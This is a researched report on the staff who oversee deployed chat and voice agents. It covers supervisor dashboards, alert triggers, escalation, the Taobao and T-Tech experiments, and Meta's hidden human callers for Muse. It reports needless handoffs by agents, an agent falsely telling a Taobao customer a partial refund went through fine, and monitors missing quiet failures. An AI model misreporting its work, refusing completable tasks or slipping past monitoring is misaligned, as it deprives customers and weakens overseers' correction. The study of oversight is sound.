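# The People Who Run Deployed Chat and Voice Agents, and Whether They Oversee Them

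## What a chat or voice agent is and who works behind it

A chat or voice agent is software that holds conversations with customers or members of the public, by text or over the phone, on behalf of a company or public body. Many agents can also change a booking, issue a refund or open a case. Banks, shops, phone companies and welfare offices use them for questions that would otherwise go to a contact centre.

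People still work behind these agents, watching conversations, taking over the ones that go wrong, grading transcripts and rewriting the agents' instructions. A company can have many people doing this work without having oversight, which here means that people can notice when an agent is doing wrong and can stop or change it in time.

### How an agent answers

When a customer of a furniture shop writes that a table arrived with a cracked leg and asks for a refund, the shop's software sends a package of text to a language model, the kind of AI that produces text in response to text. The package contains the system prompt, which is the shop's standing written instructions on what tone to take, what the model may promise, and when to hand over to a person. It also contains the conversation so far and, usually, a few passages from the knowledge base, the collection of articles and policies that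 the agent searches before it answers.

The model produces a reply from all this. If the shop has connected the agent to its order system, the model can also produce a request for an action, such as looking up the order or refunding the customer. Ordinary software carries out the request, or blocks it if it exceeds some limit, and returns the result to the model. The model then writes to the customer. The process repeats with the next message.

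The model has no other source for the shop's current rules. If the article on returns is out of date, the reply will probably be out of date too, and just as fluent as a correct one. The model can also get the rule wrong when it is given the correct article.

The agent hands some conversations over to a person, which is called escalation. This can happen because the customer asks for it or because the agent fails to find an answer. It can also be planned from the start, as when the agent collects the order number and a description of the damage, and a staff member handles the rest of the request.

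A voice agent usually adds speech recognition, which turns the caller's words into text, and speech synthesis, which turns the reply into sound. Some newer systems handle the audio in a single model. If the software gets a spoken order number wrong, the transcript may show the wrong number too, and someone who reads only the transcript can't tell.

### Why the work does not end at launch

An agent's correct answers can become wrong even if no one has changed the agent. The shop might extend its return period from 14 days to 30, or a new sofa might turn out to have a defect that no article mentions. The AI vendor might replace the model with a newer one that follows the same system prompt a little differently. Customers might also ask things at Christmas that they never asked in June.

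Intercom's *2026 customer service planning series* warns that without a clear owner, a 2% dip in an agent's performance becomes a 10% drop within days. Intercom sells such an agent and offers no data for those figures, but the general point about ownership is much older than its product.

Between February and July 2018, researchers working with the French telecoms company Orange interviewed seven developers and designers and followed one chatbot project from the inside. Chatbots then ran on scripts. The software matched the customer's words to an "intent", a category such as "lost password", and sent back an answer someone had already written. Orange's *Behind the scenes of chatbot production* describes how the team had to imagine the dialogues and write them out like a play. After launch, the team had to keep adding synonyms, misspellings and new topics, because the software could not pick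 up new terms by itself. The supplier had claimed that its system was self-learning, but a member of the project told the researchers that this was not true.

The second surprise was that only developers could get into the supplier's system. A designer who spotted a misunderstood question presumably had to ask a developer to correct it. One project and seven interviews are not enough to tell how common the problem was, but Orange was writing about its own difficulties, which companies do not often exaggerate.

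The Norwegian welfare agency Nav, which administers pensions and benefits, launched a chatbot named Frida the same summer. *Developing human/AI interactions for chat-based customer services* (Vassilakopoulou et al., 2022) reports on workshops with the service staff who worked alongside it. Two of the four researchers were Nav employees. About one in five inquiries went on to a live chat with a person. The worker would ask the citizen to wait a minute, then skim the log for the misunderstanding that had caused the transfer. Workers could have three such chats open at once, and one worker wished Frida would supply a summary.

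The staff also used Frida to detect faults in Nav's services, because a sudden rise in questions about one topic usually meant that something had broken. "Chatbot coaches" then wrote new answers, while colleagues told the web editors and recorded messages for people who phoned in. At Nav, the people who noticed a fault sat close to the people who could do something about it.

Some workers in the study looked things up in Frida while they were chatting with citizens, and one explained that the chatbot "will always have the latest regulations". That is reasonable as long as the coaches keep Frida up to date. If they fall behind, a worker who might have caught a wrong answer from Frida would be checking it against Frida itself.

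At Nav, the contact centre itself wrote the chatbot's answers. *Reconfiguring human-AI collaboration* (Parmiggiani, Vassilakopoulou and Pappas, 2024) describes a similar arrangement at a Scandinavian labour and welfare agency, where caseworkers' duties grew to include training the chatbot as well as answering the public.

### What language models changed

When agents were scripted, much of this maintenance was tedious. Jia and Pai (2021), in *A recipe for building a conversational AI team*, drew on Google's work with contact centres to list the roles a company needed. Their core team had a conversational architect, a bot developer and a tester, with a copywriter as a useful addition. The copywriter would write 10 to 15 variations of a sentence like "I want to book a flight to Paris" so that the software had more phrasings to match against. Language models can handle most such variation without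 this help, so there is now less of this work.

Nav's chatbot still matches words to patterns it has been trained to recognise, but it now also uses language models to identify meaning, according to a Nav page updated on October 21, 2026. Some answers are approved text from Nav's advisers, while others include AI-generated text, which Nav labels as such.

Job adverts from Oslo show the same mixture. Job Solution Norway's *AI Trainer*, for a post starting in January 2025, asks for someone to design and test dialogue flows and analyse conversations, tasks a chatbot trainer would have recognised in 2019. It also asks that person to "plan, build, and prompt LLM [large language model] modules". The Muse's *Chatbot Trainer*, an advert for a job at the IT outsourcing firm Infosys, asks for Python, JavaScript and experience of connecting software systems. Two adverts are thin evidence of a trend,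 but a contact-centre worker who understood customers' questions well would have struggled to get the Infosys job without those technical skills.

The bigger change is that nobody has read the answer before it goes out.

A scripted agent could only send sentences that somebody had written, so an editor could check every possible answer in advance. When an agent generates its answers, staff write its instructions and source articles, and they learn how it uses them by testing it and reading its conversations afterwards. They therefore rely more on review and less on writing than the staff of scripted agents did.

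Faults are also harder to trace. In a script, somebody finds the bad sentence and edits it. A bad generated answer may come from the article, the search that fetched it, the system prompt or the model. Scripted systems had a milder version of this problem. In *Transparency in Maintenance of Recruitment Chatbots*, Kuksenok and Praß (2019), of the Berlin chatbot company jobpal, complained that errors could combine software bugs, poor data and badly designed conversation flows, and could confuse developers as well as users.

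### The jobs

Titles vary a great deal from one company to the next. The work itself divides roughly like this:

| Role | What the person does | What the person normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Live supervisor | Watches conversations as they happen and steps in | Conversations in progress |
| Escalation worker | Takes over and finishes conversations that the agent passes on | Escalated conversations and their logs |
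| Reviewer, or QA (quality assurance) reviewer | Reads or listens to conversations and grades them | A selection of finished conversations |
| Conversation designer | Writes and revises what the agent says, asks and does at each point | Tests, transcripts, reports from colleagues |
| Knowledge-base editor | Keeps the articles and policies correct | Articles, and reports of gaps in them |
| Manager who owns the agent | Decides what the agent may do and sets its targets | Performance figures and complaints |

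One person often holds several of these roles. Martijn, van Hooijdonk and colleagues (2023), in *Reconfiguring the Customer Service Domain*, interviewed 28 managers, conversation designers and service staff in the Netherlands in 2021. Two of the designers, at a utility company, still served customers. At a finance company, the whole design team had come from customer care. Designers with this experience know what customers ask, which is hard to learn from a dashboard.

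Intercom divides the work differently. Its "AI operations lead" reads conversations, sets the agent's limits and sends each problem to whoever can fix it. A knowledge manager and a conversation designer do roughly what the table describes. A "support automation specialist" builds the connections that let the agent take actions such as issuing refunds, a job that hardly existed when chatbots only answered questions.

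Someone also has to be responsible for the content. *A Public AI Service for Health-Related Questions on Helsenorge*, from Norway's directorate of health (Helsedirektoratet), recommends continuous quality monitoring and a single body in charge of knowledge and information management. When responsibility is split, two departments can each assume that the other has updated an article, for example the one on returns.

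None of this is the same as labelling data before a model's release, although people in both lines of work go by the title "AI trainer". Labellers write or rank sample answers, and a developer uses the results to adjust the model itself, which may then serve thousands of companies. The staff behind a deployed agent mostly leave the model alone and change what surrounds it. Nav's chatbot is a good illustration. According to Nav, it does not learn from conversations, and Nav does not use them to train the language model. Nav does keep them for 90 days, for quality assurance and improvement among other purposes. If a citizen gets a wrong answer on Monday, nothing in that conversation corrects the answer on Tuesday. A person has to do it. (The line was blurrier in the scripted years, when trainers supplied example phrases to a system already in use.)

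### Who employs them

Nav employed its own coaches and advisers. The simplest arrangement is for the company running the agent to employ everyone who works on it, but often it doesn't. The Job Solution Norway post, for example, was a temporary contract through a staffing firm, and the consultant would work alongside the client's own trainers.

Vendors also do some of the work. The chatbot company Boost.ai writes in *Will robots take my job* that the client's own trainers read the logs and adjust the answers, while the vendor maintains the underlying technology. At jobpal, a few of the client's recruiters maintained the answers, and a jobpal project manager analysed the errors, suggested improvements and reported problems to the developers. Kuksenok and Praß worried about how much depended on that one contact.

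Front-line staff often work for an outsourcing firm, sometimes on another continent. For *Empowered, Confident, and Prepared*, a study for the software company Salesforce, Mahar and Bennett (2019) spent five nights at two call centres in Manila that served the same fitness technology company. The workers there did not yet work with a chatbot, so the study shows only the conditions into which one would be introduced. After each phone call, a worker had about 15 seconds to write up the case before the next one. Supervisors walked the floor within earshot, and the researchers could not get workers to criticise how the centre ran. Mahar and Bennett describe such workers as the least visible to decision-makers at headquarters. They would be very badly placed to report that the client's new agent was misquoting the client's policy.

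The people behind an agent may also work for gig platforms, which pay them by the task or the hour. Some of the work companies buy through these platforms is human fallback, where a worker completes a task the agent appeared to be doing.

### The conversations that reach nobody

Managers often watch the containment rate most closely, which is the share of conversations that end without reaching a person, whether or not the agent solved the problem. The managers whom Martijn and colleagues interviewed saw containment as the ideal, mainly because it saves money. "Everything a chatbot can handle, I do not need an expensive employee for," one of them said. The conversation designers, however, wanted customers to be able to reach a person and objected to treating containment as the only measure of success.

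The designers had a point, because containment includes customers who gave up as well as those who got an answer. In one quarter, jobpal's chatbots answered 70% of incoming questions without escalation, and recruiters approved about 60% of those answers without correction. If they reviewed all of those answers, about 42 of every 100 questions got an answer that a recruiter accepted unchanged. Even that figure may overstate the chatbots' success, since Kuksenok and Praß thought much of the approval was passive agreement with the machine's suggestions.

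Vassilakopoulou and colleagues report that at peak demand, Nav's chatbot, Frida, handled as many inquiries as 220 members of staff could have. Yet *Chatboten Frida og utvikling i kanalbruk hos Nav* (McVey, 2025) reports that in Nav's surveys, users were less likely to say they had got an answer from the chatbot than from any other channel of the contact centre. In June 2022, after almost two years, Nav removed the chatbot's icon from most of its website. Contacts with staff should have risen if Frida had been keeping people off the phones, but McVey found that they kept falling at about the same pace as before. McVey's likely explanation is that many people contact Nav about their own case, which Frida had no access to. The continued fall is a reason to be cautious about the figure of 220, but it does not prove that the chatbot saved no work, because the comparison has no control group and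 Frida remained available through links on a few pages.

Containment matters for oversight as well as for service, because the more conversations an agent contains, the less of its work escalation workers see. The service staff in the Dutch interviews mostly saw the conversations the chatbot handed over to them, and had little idea of what happened in the rest. In 2021 the share they missed was fairly small at most of those organisations, whose chatbots resolved fewer than 20% of conversations. Intercom now writes about agents that handle 50 to 70% of incoming volume.

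The furniture shop from earlier has extended its return period from 14 days to 30 but forgotten to update the article. A customer writes on day 20, the agent replies that the return period is over, and the customer leaves. The conversation counts as contained, so no escalation worker hears of it. A reviewer might come across the transcript, but would have to know the new rule to see the mistake, and may only be able to give the conversation a low grade. The knowledge-base editor could correct the article in a minute but doesn't know it is wrong. The manager sees a healthy containment rate. Which of these people could have noticed the fault, and which could have changed anything?

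## Watching live conversations and taking over

Of the people behind the furniture shop's agent, only the live supervisor could have helped the customer on day 20 before they left. The others find out later, if at all. But a supervisor can only help with conversations that appear on the screen, and software usually chooses which ones appear.

### The supervisor's screen

Google Cloud's *User guide* to supervising virtual agents describes Supervisor assist, a tool Google sells to companies that run phone agents on its platform. The software scans every conversation for warning signs and flags the ones that meet the company's criteria. A supervisor opens a dashboard and clicks "Make me available." The software then assigns calls to available supervisors in turn, and they see only the flagged ones.

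Google Cloud's companion *User guide* to supervising human staff describes the display in more detail. Beside the transcript, the supervisor sees a score between −1 and 1 for the mood of each customer message, and a running score for the conversation so far. Each alert has a status, such as "created" or "acknowledged", so a manager can list the alerts that nobody has picked up and quickly check whether anyone is monitoring the conversations.

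Software therefore does the monitoring, and supervisors look only at the conversations it flags. This is sensible when there are hundreds of calls at once, but supervisors can't tell what the software misses. Waiting for rare alerts also dulls people's attention.

Google Cloud's *Supervisor assist overview* lists fewer lost customers, opportunities to sell more, and better containment as benefits of the tool, because supervisors can "guide conversations toward a successful resolution". It also says companies can launch agents faster because human oversight reduces the risk. A company that does this puts a less proven agent in front of customers and depends on good alerts to catch what goes wrong.

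### What sets off an alert

Google offers two kinds of trigger, and a company can use either or both. One is the mood score. In Google's example, an alert goes off when the score drops below −0.01, which is barely negative. Many people who contact customer service sound unhappy because they have a problem, so a company that kept this threshold would probably send its supervisors more alerts than they could handle. If it sets the threshold much lower, mildly unhappy customers won't trigger an alert.

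The other trigger, AI coach, checks the conversation against conditions the company has written. The company can also combine the two triggers. An alert that requires both an unhappy customer and a matching condition will go off less often than one that requires either, and will miss more problems.

Google tells supervisors who want to try out the tool to phone their own agent, "express negative sentiments" and check that the call appears on the dashboard. A more useful test would be to phone the agent, get a wrong answer, say thank you and see whether the call appears. If mood is the only trigger, it probably won't, because a caller like the furniture customer, who politely accepts that the return period is over, shows no anger for the software to detect.

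A written condition might do better. If the shop had asked for an alert whenever the agent refused a refund, a supervisor who knew about the new 30-day rule could have corrected the mistake during the conversation. But someone would have had to think of that condition beforehand, and the shop had already forgotten to update the article. Cresta, which sells a rival tool, also lists low confidence as a warning sign. That probably wouldn't help here either, because an agent that correctly repeats a clear article is unlikely to register low confidence.

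Quiet failures like this may be common. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested 20 models with simulated customers of different temperaments, one of whom kept doubting their own memory. The agent was supposed to check the record and tell the customer what it showed. When company policy already required a check, agents did this in 108 of 126 conversations. Otherwise, they did it in only 208 of 809, because they tended to accept the customer's self-correction and move on. A customer like that may get the wrong answer and not complain.

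Software isn't very reliable at spotting frustration, either. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions distressed customers and routes them to the right team. Automated grading of its conversations agreed with human graders 76 to 92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration. The agent did better at handoffs, with precision and recall both above 90%. That means more than nine in ten of its handoffs were warranted, and it made more than nine in ten of those it should have made. Perhaps it is easier to tell that a customer needs a person than how the customer feels. If so, companies should put more effort into written conditions for handoffs and less into mood scores.

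### Who decides

An alert alone does not transfer the customer. Under Google's set-up, the supervisor reads the flagged conversation and can click "Transfer to agent", where "agent" means a member of staff. The software agent can also start the transfer. It is instructed to end the session and mark it as escalated when a customer asks for a person.

Some companies leave the supervisor out of the decision to take over a conversation. Klaviyo's *How to configure escalation rules* describes written rules that the software checks before the agent composes a reply. If a shopper's message matches a rule, the agent stops and the handoff begins. The manager who wrote the rule has, in effect, already made the decision. This has a large advantage over any alert, because the agent stops before it can send the customer a bad answer. But a rule that checks only the customer's message cannot catch a mistake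 in the agent's reply.

Agents that decide for themselves when to hand over a conversation often hand over ones they should have finished. In *PersonaChatBench*, where a handoff was possible, agents handed over 3.8% of conversations with a neutral customer and 31.2% (179 of 574) with a type of customer who kept the conversation going after the agent had announced its decision. Graders marked 152 of those 179 handoffs as wrong. In one case that the researchers followed across all 20 models, three models answered the customer's last question from information they had already looked up and closed the case, as the policy required. The other 17 passed the case to a manager.

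Each needless handoff takes up a worker whom another customer may need, so some companies adjust their escalation rules to match staffing. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) mention in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can change its agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight. That is understandable, but the same problem might then reach a person on a quiet Tuesday and stay with the agent on a busy Saturday. A company that does this should at least record when it changed the threshold, or its escalation figures will be impossible to interpret.

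Wang and colleagues also modeled mathematically how several agents share one person's attention. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search for it, ask the person, or work on parts of the task that don't need it. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. They proved that nobody can find the best order by scoring each agent's question separately and working down the list, because the right choice depends on what else is waiting. It can also be better for an agent with other work to ask early, since it can keep working while it waits.

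Their own method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another. In simulated cases, it cut costs by 18 to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that the person's answers are always right and that the agent can identify what it is missing, so it fits a polite booking query better than an angry complaint about a wrong refund. The results are still a good argument against a supervisor's queue that just puts the angriest customer first.

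### Taking over

UltraCart's *AI supervisor* documentation, for an online-shop platform with a phone agent, describes several ways for a supervisor to monitor a call or step in. The supervisor can listen silently or "whisper", which means sending the agent short written messages during the call, at most about one a second to avoid overloading it. To take over fully, the supervisor can have the agent tell the customer that a person is joining and then leave the call, or can cut the agent off without warning.

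Whispering is attractive because the customer doesn't have to wait for a person, and the conversation may still count as contained. But it also hides the fault. If a supervisor whispers "the return period is now 30 days", this customer gets the refund, but the article will still be wrong when the next customer asks.

The worker who takes over needs to know what has already happened. According to Salesforce, which supplies OpenTable's agent, the worker there gets the full transcript, so the diner doesn't have to repeat anything. Google's set-up also includes an automatic summary, which is what the Nav worker wanted from Frida. But a summary can contain mistakes. If it wrongly lists a refund request as outside the return period, a hurried worker may confirm the refusal without checking.

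Someone also has to be available to take over. During business hours, OpenTable's agent transfers the diner to a member of staff. At night, it takes a name and email address and opens a case for the next day. That may be good enough for a question about a booking next month, but it doesn't help someone who is standing outside a restaurant that night and has just learned it has no record of their table.

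Companies also differ on who finishes the conversation. On Taobao, the Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, a worker who takes over a chat keeps it until the end. In one chat, a customer had paid 653 yuan but received a refund of only 598. The agent apologised, then said the refund had gone through without a problem. A worker took over, checked the order, and found a service fee that the customer hadn't included in the refund request. The worker refunded the rest, and the customer thanked them. Alibaba also ran an experiment that shows how often takeovers succeed like this.

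### The Taobao experiment

Taobao has about 38,000 gig workers answering customers online, according to *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from the Tuck School of Business. Tuck professor Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu and other researchers studied what happened when some of these workers began to supervise an agent. The experiment ran from August 15 to 31, 2024, and they published the results in May 2026.

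They randomly split 647 workers into two groups. The 345 workers in the control group handled all their chats themselves. The other 302 supervised an agent that took eligible chats, mostly routine matters with a standard procedure, and handled the rest themselves. Two algorithms monitored the agent's chats, one for requests beyond the agent's abilities and the other for frustration or doubts about the service. Either could pass a chat to the worker, who could also step in without an alert.

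The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the experiment began. Using a method called difference-in-differences, the researchers measured how each group's results changed between the first and second halves of August, then subtracted the control group's change from the supervising group's. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a big sale. Because workers were randomly assigned to get the agent, the remaining difference is good evidence of the combined effect of the agent and its supervision.

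Only 5.8% of the chats were eligible for the agent. The researchers estimate that these chats became 16.8% shorter and that their average rating fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. When they analyzed the data by day, they found no statistically clear change in the share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days, but a second analysis by hour showed a rise of 2.5 percentage points. Across all chats, eligible or not, duration fell by 3.2%, with no clear change in quality.

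A drop of 0.412 is large relative to the average rating of 3.57. It should be read with caution, mainly because customers rated only 17% of chats. But the response rate stayed similar in both groups, so a rush of angry raters in one of them is unlikely to explain the result.

The researchers then sorted 11,069 supervised chats by how they had reached a worker and paired each one with a similar chat from the control group. The table shows the difference between the supervised chats and their matches.

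| How the chat reached a worker | Chats | Duration, researchers' figure | Duration, converted | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert for a technical reason | 4,879 (44.1%) | +19.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Alert for customer emotion | 954 (8.6%) | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker's own choice | 1,362 (12.3%) | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
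| It never did | 3,874 (35.0%) | −64.6% | −48% | No clear change | −0.858 |

The two duration columns differ because the researchers analysed the logarithm of duration and read the results directly as percentages. Converting the results correctly makes little difference for small changes (the 16.8% above becomes 15.5%) but a larger one for big changes. Chats that the agent finished alone were about half as long as their human equivalents, not a third as long as the direct reading implies.

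Supervision worked when the problem was technical. The worker took longer than one who had handled the chat from the start, but the customer was no less satisfied and no more likely to get in touch again. Chats that reached a worker because of the customer's mood went badly on every measure. Chats that workers took over on their own initiative fell in between, with lower ratings but, if anything, fewer repeat contacts.

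The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on alerts. These chats triggered no alert and no worker saw a reason to step in, yet their ratings fell almost as much as those of chats in which customers had become visibly angry. The researchers suspect the agent's communication style, because these customers were no more likely to return with the same problem. They may be right, since a customer can get a correct answer and still resent how it was delivered.

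Multiplying each group's rating loss by its share of the chats gives a rough estimate of how much each group contributed to the total loss. About two-thirds came from chats that never reached a worker, and less than a fifth came from chats with an emotional alert. Most of the loss would therefore have remained even if workers had handled every angry customer perfectly.

### Did the workers step in too late?

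The researchers conclude that early intervention is essential. Emotional alerts tended to come late in the chat, after customers had become quite irritated. Technical alerts and the workers' own takeovers came much earlier, while customers were only moderately annoyed, and those chats turned out better.

They also found that workers put less effort into chats they took over after an emotional alert. A language model graded the workers' messages, and its grades agreed closely with those of two trained research assistants on a sample. After these alerts, workers sent 8.9 messages on average, against 9.9 or 10.0 in the other escalated chats, and did less to seek information or offer solutions. The model judged 44% of these workers proactive, against 57 or 58% in the other groups. Empathy was about the same. The researchers compare the reduced effort to learned helplessness, the passivity of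 people who have come to believe that nothing they do will matter. Lu's simpler explanation is that workers know how hard it is to turn such a customer around, so they try less.

Some of these measures support that explanation better than others. Workers contributed 43% of the exchanges in chats with emotional alerts, against 60 or 65% in other chats, but a worker who joins late will have a smaller share regardless of effort. Their replies took 21 seconds on average after an emotional alert and 20 after a technical one, a difference too small to suggest despair. The drop in proactivity is stronger evidence, though workers may have offered fewer solutions because fewer were left.

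The larger difficulty is that the experiment randomised workers but not timing. The escalation types are groups that formed during the chats, so the researchers could only pair them with control chats that had started in a similar way. They matched on the kind of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the customer's and worker's histories, among other things. This matching was careful, but it cannot account for what happened later in the chats.

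A chat in which a polite customer becomes furious is matched with a control chat that also begins politely but may not turn sour. Some of the furious customers would have lost their temper with a person too, because their parcel was lost or the rules were unfair. The comparison attributes all of that to the agent and the late takeover, so the true damage from an emotional escalation is probably smaller than 0.928 points, though nobody can tell by how much.

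The workers' own takeovers have the opposite problem, because workers chose which chats to enter and may have picked those they thought they could save. Technical alerts come early partly because a request the agent isn't meant to handle is often obvious from the first few messages. Chats entered early therefore overlap with easy ones, and this experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of difficulty.

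The same reasoning makes the result for chats without escalation harder to dismiss. If anything, those should have been the easy ones.

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial check, using a randomised experiment at a Chinese lender that used AI callers to chase late payments. Each month the lender randomly selected a tenth of new overdue debts above 300 yuan. An AI called half of these borrowers until the fifth day, when people took over. People called the other half from the start. By day 5, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than people had. After people took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, then barely narrowed further for the rest of the year.

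So people could repair most of the damage even after five days, which is more encouraging than the result from Taobao's angry chats. But a little of the damage lasted, and borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 monthly payments. When the first call came from an inexperienced person, the effect wore off within days. These AI callers date from around 2021 and were much cruder than current agents, and the takeover happened between calls rather than during one. The lender tried only one handover date in this experiment, so the results can't show whether handing over on day 2 would have been better than on day 6.

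Early intervention is still a reasonable policy, since a customer with a problem the agent can't solve gains nothing from waiting longer. But earlier alerts probably won't recover the whole difference in the Taobao table. The company could easily measure their effect by giving a random half of its chats a more sensitive alert and comparing all the chats in each half, including those in which the alert never went off.

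### Newer models

The Taobao agent is more than two years old, a long time for this technology. More recent field evidence is more favorable to agents, although none of it comes from a repeat of Alibaba's test.

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at T-Tech that can hand control to a worker before it acts, without waiting for the customer to get annoyed. The company first recorded how its workers handled cases, down to individual clicks. A model trained on these records then suggested the next step, and workers accepted or corrected it. A second model learned from those corrections to estimate how likely a worker was to accept a step. The system now carries out important steps, such as sending a message, only when that estimate is high enough. Otherwise a worker takes over,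 and the system resumes where the worker leaves off.

In a randomised comparison with about 15,000 customers per group, the system finished 45% of sessions without a worker. The average time a worker spent on each customer fell from 227 seconds to 139. Workers who graded the results without knowing which group they came from found no significant difference in correctness.

This is a better time to interrupt a worker than after the customer has started swearing, but it works only if the second model's estimates are good. The company sets the threshold by choosing what share of the steps that pass should be ones a worker would have accepted. If it chooses 90%, a worker would have changed up to one in ten of them. Many of those would be harmless, since 37.2% of the rejections the researchers analysed were due to personal preference or involved optional steps. The system was much better at operating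 the software than at talking to people. While workers were still approving each important step, they accepted 91.7% of the suggested chat transfers but only 50.8% of the suggested messages to customers.

Borovkov and colleagues measured correctness and time but did not report customer ratings. Correctness alone can't show whether T-Tech's customers were happy. On Taobao, ratings fell sharply even though repeat contacts hardly changed.

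The digital bank Nubank did measure satisfaction. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports on five agents that the bank tested on live customers. The bank asks customers straight after the conversation how likely they are to recommend the service, and the satisfaction score is based on their answers. Four of the agents scored within about 1 to 10 points of expert staff. The gap was larger for the debt management agent, which fits with what Choi and colleagues found about debt collection.

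These tests compared new agents with older ones. They did not randomly assign customers to an agent or a person, and Nubank's staff receive the conversations that its agents give up on. If those customers are already annoyed, they lower the staff's satisfaction score and make the agents look better by comparison. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can usually raise satisfaction by transferring hard cases and frustrated customers to people. Nubank doesn't seem to have got its best result this way. Its card-delivery agent gained 37 points in satisfaction over earlier versions, while the share of customers who needed no person rose by 29 percentage points.

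So the gap in satisfaction has probably narrowed since 2024, at least for routine banking questions. Neither company tested whether people have become better at rescuing the conversations that still go wrong.

### One job or two

A company can have workers only supervise its agent, or have them also do ordinary customer service. Taobao chose the mixed arrangement, and workers who supervised the agent got better at the chats they handled by themselves. Those chats became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.091 points.

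The researchers think supervising the agent changed how workers divided their attention. Workers in both groups had about the same number of chats open, but those with the agent switched away from their own chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat looking at something else. A chat that the agent is handling by itself presumably needs less of a worker's attention than another customer would.

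The gain is small, but it applies to 94.2% of all chats. Averaged over all chats, it adds about 0.086 points per chat, while the loss from the chats the agent handled subtracts 0.024. That would leave customers slightly happier overall. The measured effect on all chats was positive, at 0.055 points, but too small to distinguish from chance.

This doesn't show that mixed roles work better than specialised ones, because no group in the experiment had specialists. Specialists might notice trouble sooner, because they would have no customers of their own to distract them. But they would spend their days with customers the agent had already annoyed. "Who wants that?" asks Lu, who suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for anyone who takes the job. The researchers also worry that specialists would gradually forget how the ordinary work is done.

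That last point matters most for oversight. Suppose the furniture shop's supervisor also handles returns, and approved one on day 25 this morning. When the agent tells a customer that 20 days is too late, the supervisor will see the mistake at once. A specialist who knows the rules mainly from the knowledge base would probably think the agent was right. A company that wants specialists anyway, perhaps because its customers are often upset, could have them spend some of each week on ordinary cases.

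Vendors are moving towards specialist supervisors. Cresta describes an emerging role called the "AI Supervisor", and *Supervisor Agent*, a product page from Observe.AI, advertises one supervisor for every 50 conversations, with risk alerts in under five seconds. On Taobao, where workers had about three chats open at a time, including the agent's, they took 12.3% of the supervised chats over from the agent on their own initiative, before any alert. A supervisor watching 50 conversations would have little chance of doing the same and would have to rely almost entirely on the alerts.

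## Doing the agent's task out of the customer's sight

A supervisor who takes over a conversation usually joins it openly. In a human fallback, the worker stays hidden, and the customer gets the result as if the agent had produced it. Whispering to a phone agent is a small version of this, but some companies have people do whole tasks.

### How a task reaches a worker

Suppose the furniture shop's agent has agreed to take back the table with the cracked leg and needs to book a courier that takes bookings only by phone. The agent tells the customer it is arranging the collection, and the software sends the job to a worker in a call centre. The worker sees the address, the order number and perhaps the whole conversation, phones the courier, and types the agreed time into a form. The agent then tells the customer it has booked a collection for Thursday morning.

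The shop has to decide which tasks go to workers. It can send them every task of one type, such as all phone calls. It can also let the agent try first and bring in a worker after two failed attempts, or when the software estimates that the agent will probably fail. Sending every phone call to workers is simple, but they spend time on calls the agent could have handled. The shop needs fewer workers if the agent tries first, but a courier who has already hung up on the agent twice may be annoyed by a third call.

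Trying first also misses quiet mistakes, such as a collection booked from the customer's old address, because the software records them as completed tasks.

### Meta's human callers

Meta launched its agent Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. Muse works for the customer rather than for a business. It sends emails, shops, books travel, and can phone a hairdresser to make an appointment. Drawing on internal company posts, Reuters revealed that contractors had been making some of these calls (Paul, 2026, *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*).

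Meta had started using human callers for half of its employees the week before, shortly after it began offering Muse's phone calls to the public. Employees could opt out by joining a group. Meta told them that Muse could now pass a request to a trained person "who places the call and works it through." *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta also told them to keep the product confidential.

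Meta told its staff about the test but didn't reliably tell them about each call. One employee wrote that a tester had shared information thinking software would make the call, learned only afterwards that the caller was a person, and was worried about what they had shared.

Meta used people because the AI's calls often failed. One employee had asked Muse to phone an insurance company and complained that "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI." A vice president in Meta's AI division wrote that in some tests human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%, from a "lower percentage" for the AI. Paul doesn't give that lower percentage or the number of calls, so readers can't tell whether using people made the difference in one call in ten or one in two.

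The reason the calls failed also matters. If the insurer hangs up on any machine, a better model will help only if it can pass for a human. Using a human caller avoids this problem, but Meta learns very little from the call about how to improve Muse.

The employees' main objection was privacy. "We are one bug away from unnecessary information being leaked to human callers," one of them wrote. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) had promised a "secure, private personal AI agent" that runs on its own dedicated virtual machine, a walled-off computer in the cloud. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, points out, such promises describe where the software runs and do not cover a person with a headset. Meta assured employees that the contractors had received a lot of training in keeping data safe. An employee replied that training is not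 a security mechanism, and that is a fair point, because training does not limit what a contractor can see.­

There was reason to worry about bugs. In an earlier report on Muse's launch, Paul wrote that employees testing the agent had flagged serious security flaws, including one that exposed a person's private iCloud photos.

Another employee had asked Muse to negotiate an internet and cable bill, and found from the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference during the call. The vice president apologised and promised that the contractor would not work on Meta's projects again. Meta has separate software that checks Muse's outgoing actions, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026), but it presumably doesn't check what a contractor says on the phone. In this case the customer oversaw the worker by reading the transcript.

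The vice president also conceded that "it was a miss" to start the test without proper disclosures, and said Meta had rolled the feature back for now. A spokesperson told Reuters that employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that Meta would release the feature only when it was ready and "with the proper disclosures." Both accounts of how employees felt could be true, because people who are content with a feature have less reason to write long posts about it.

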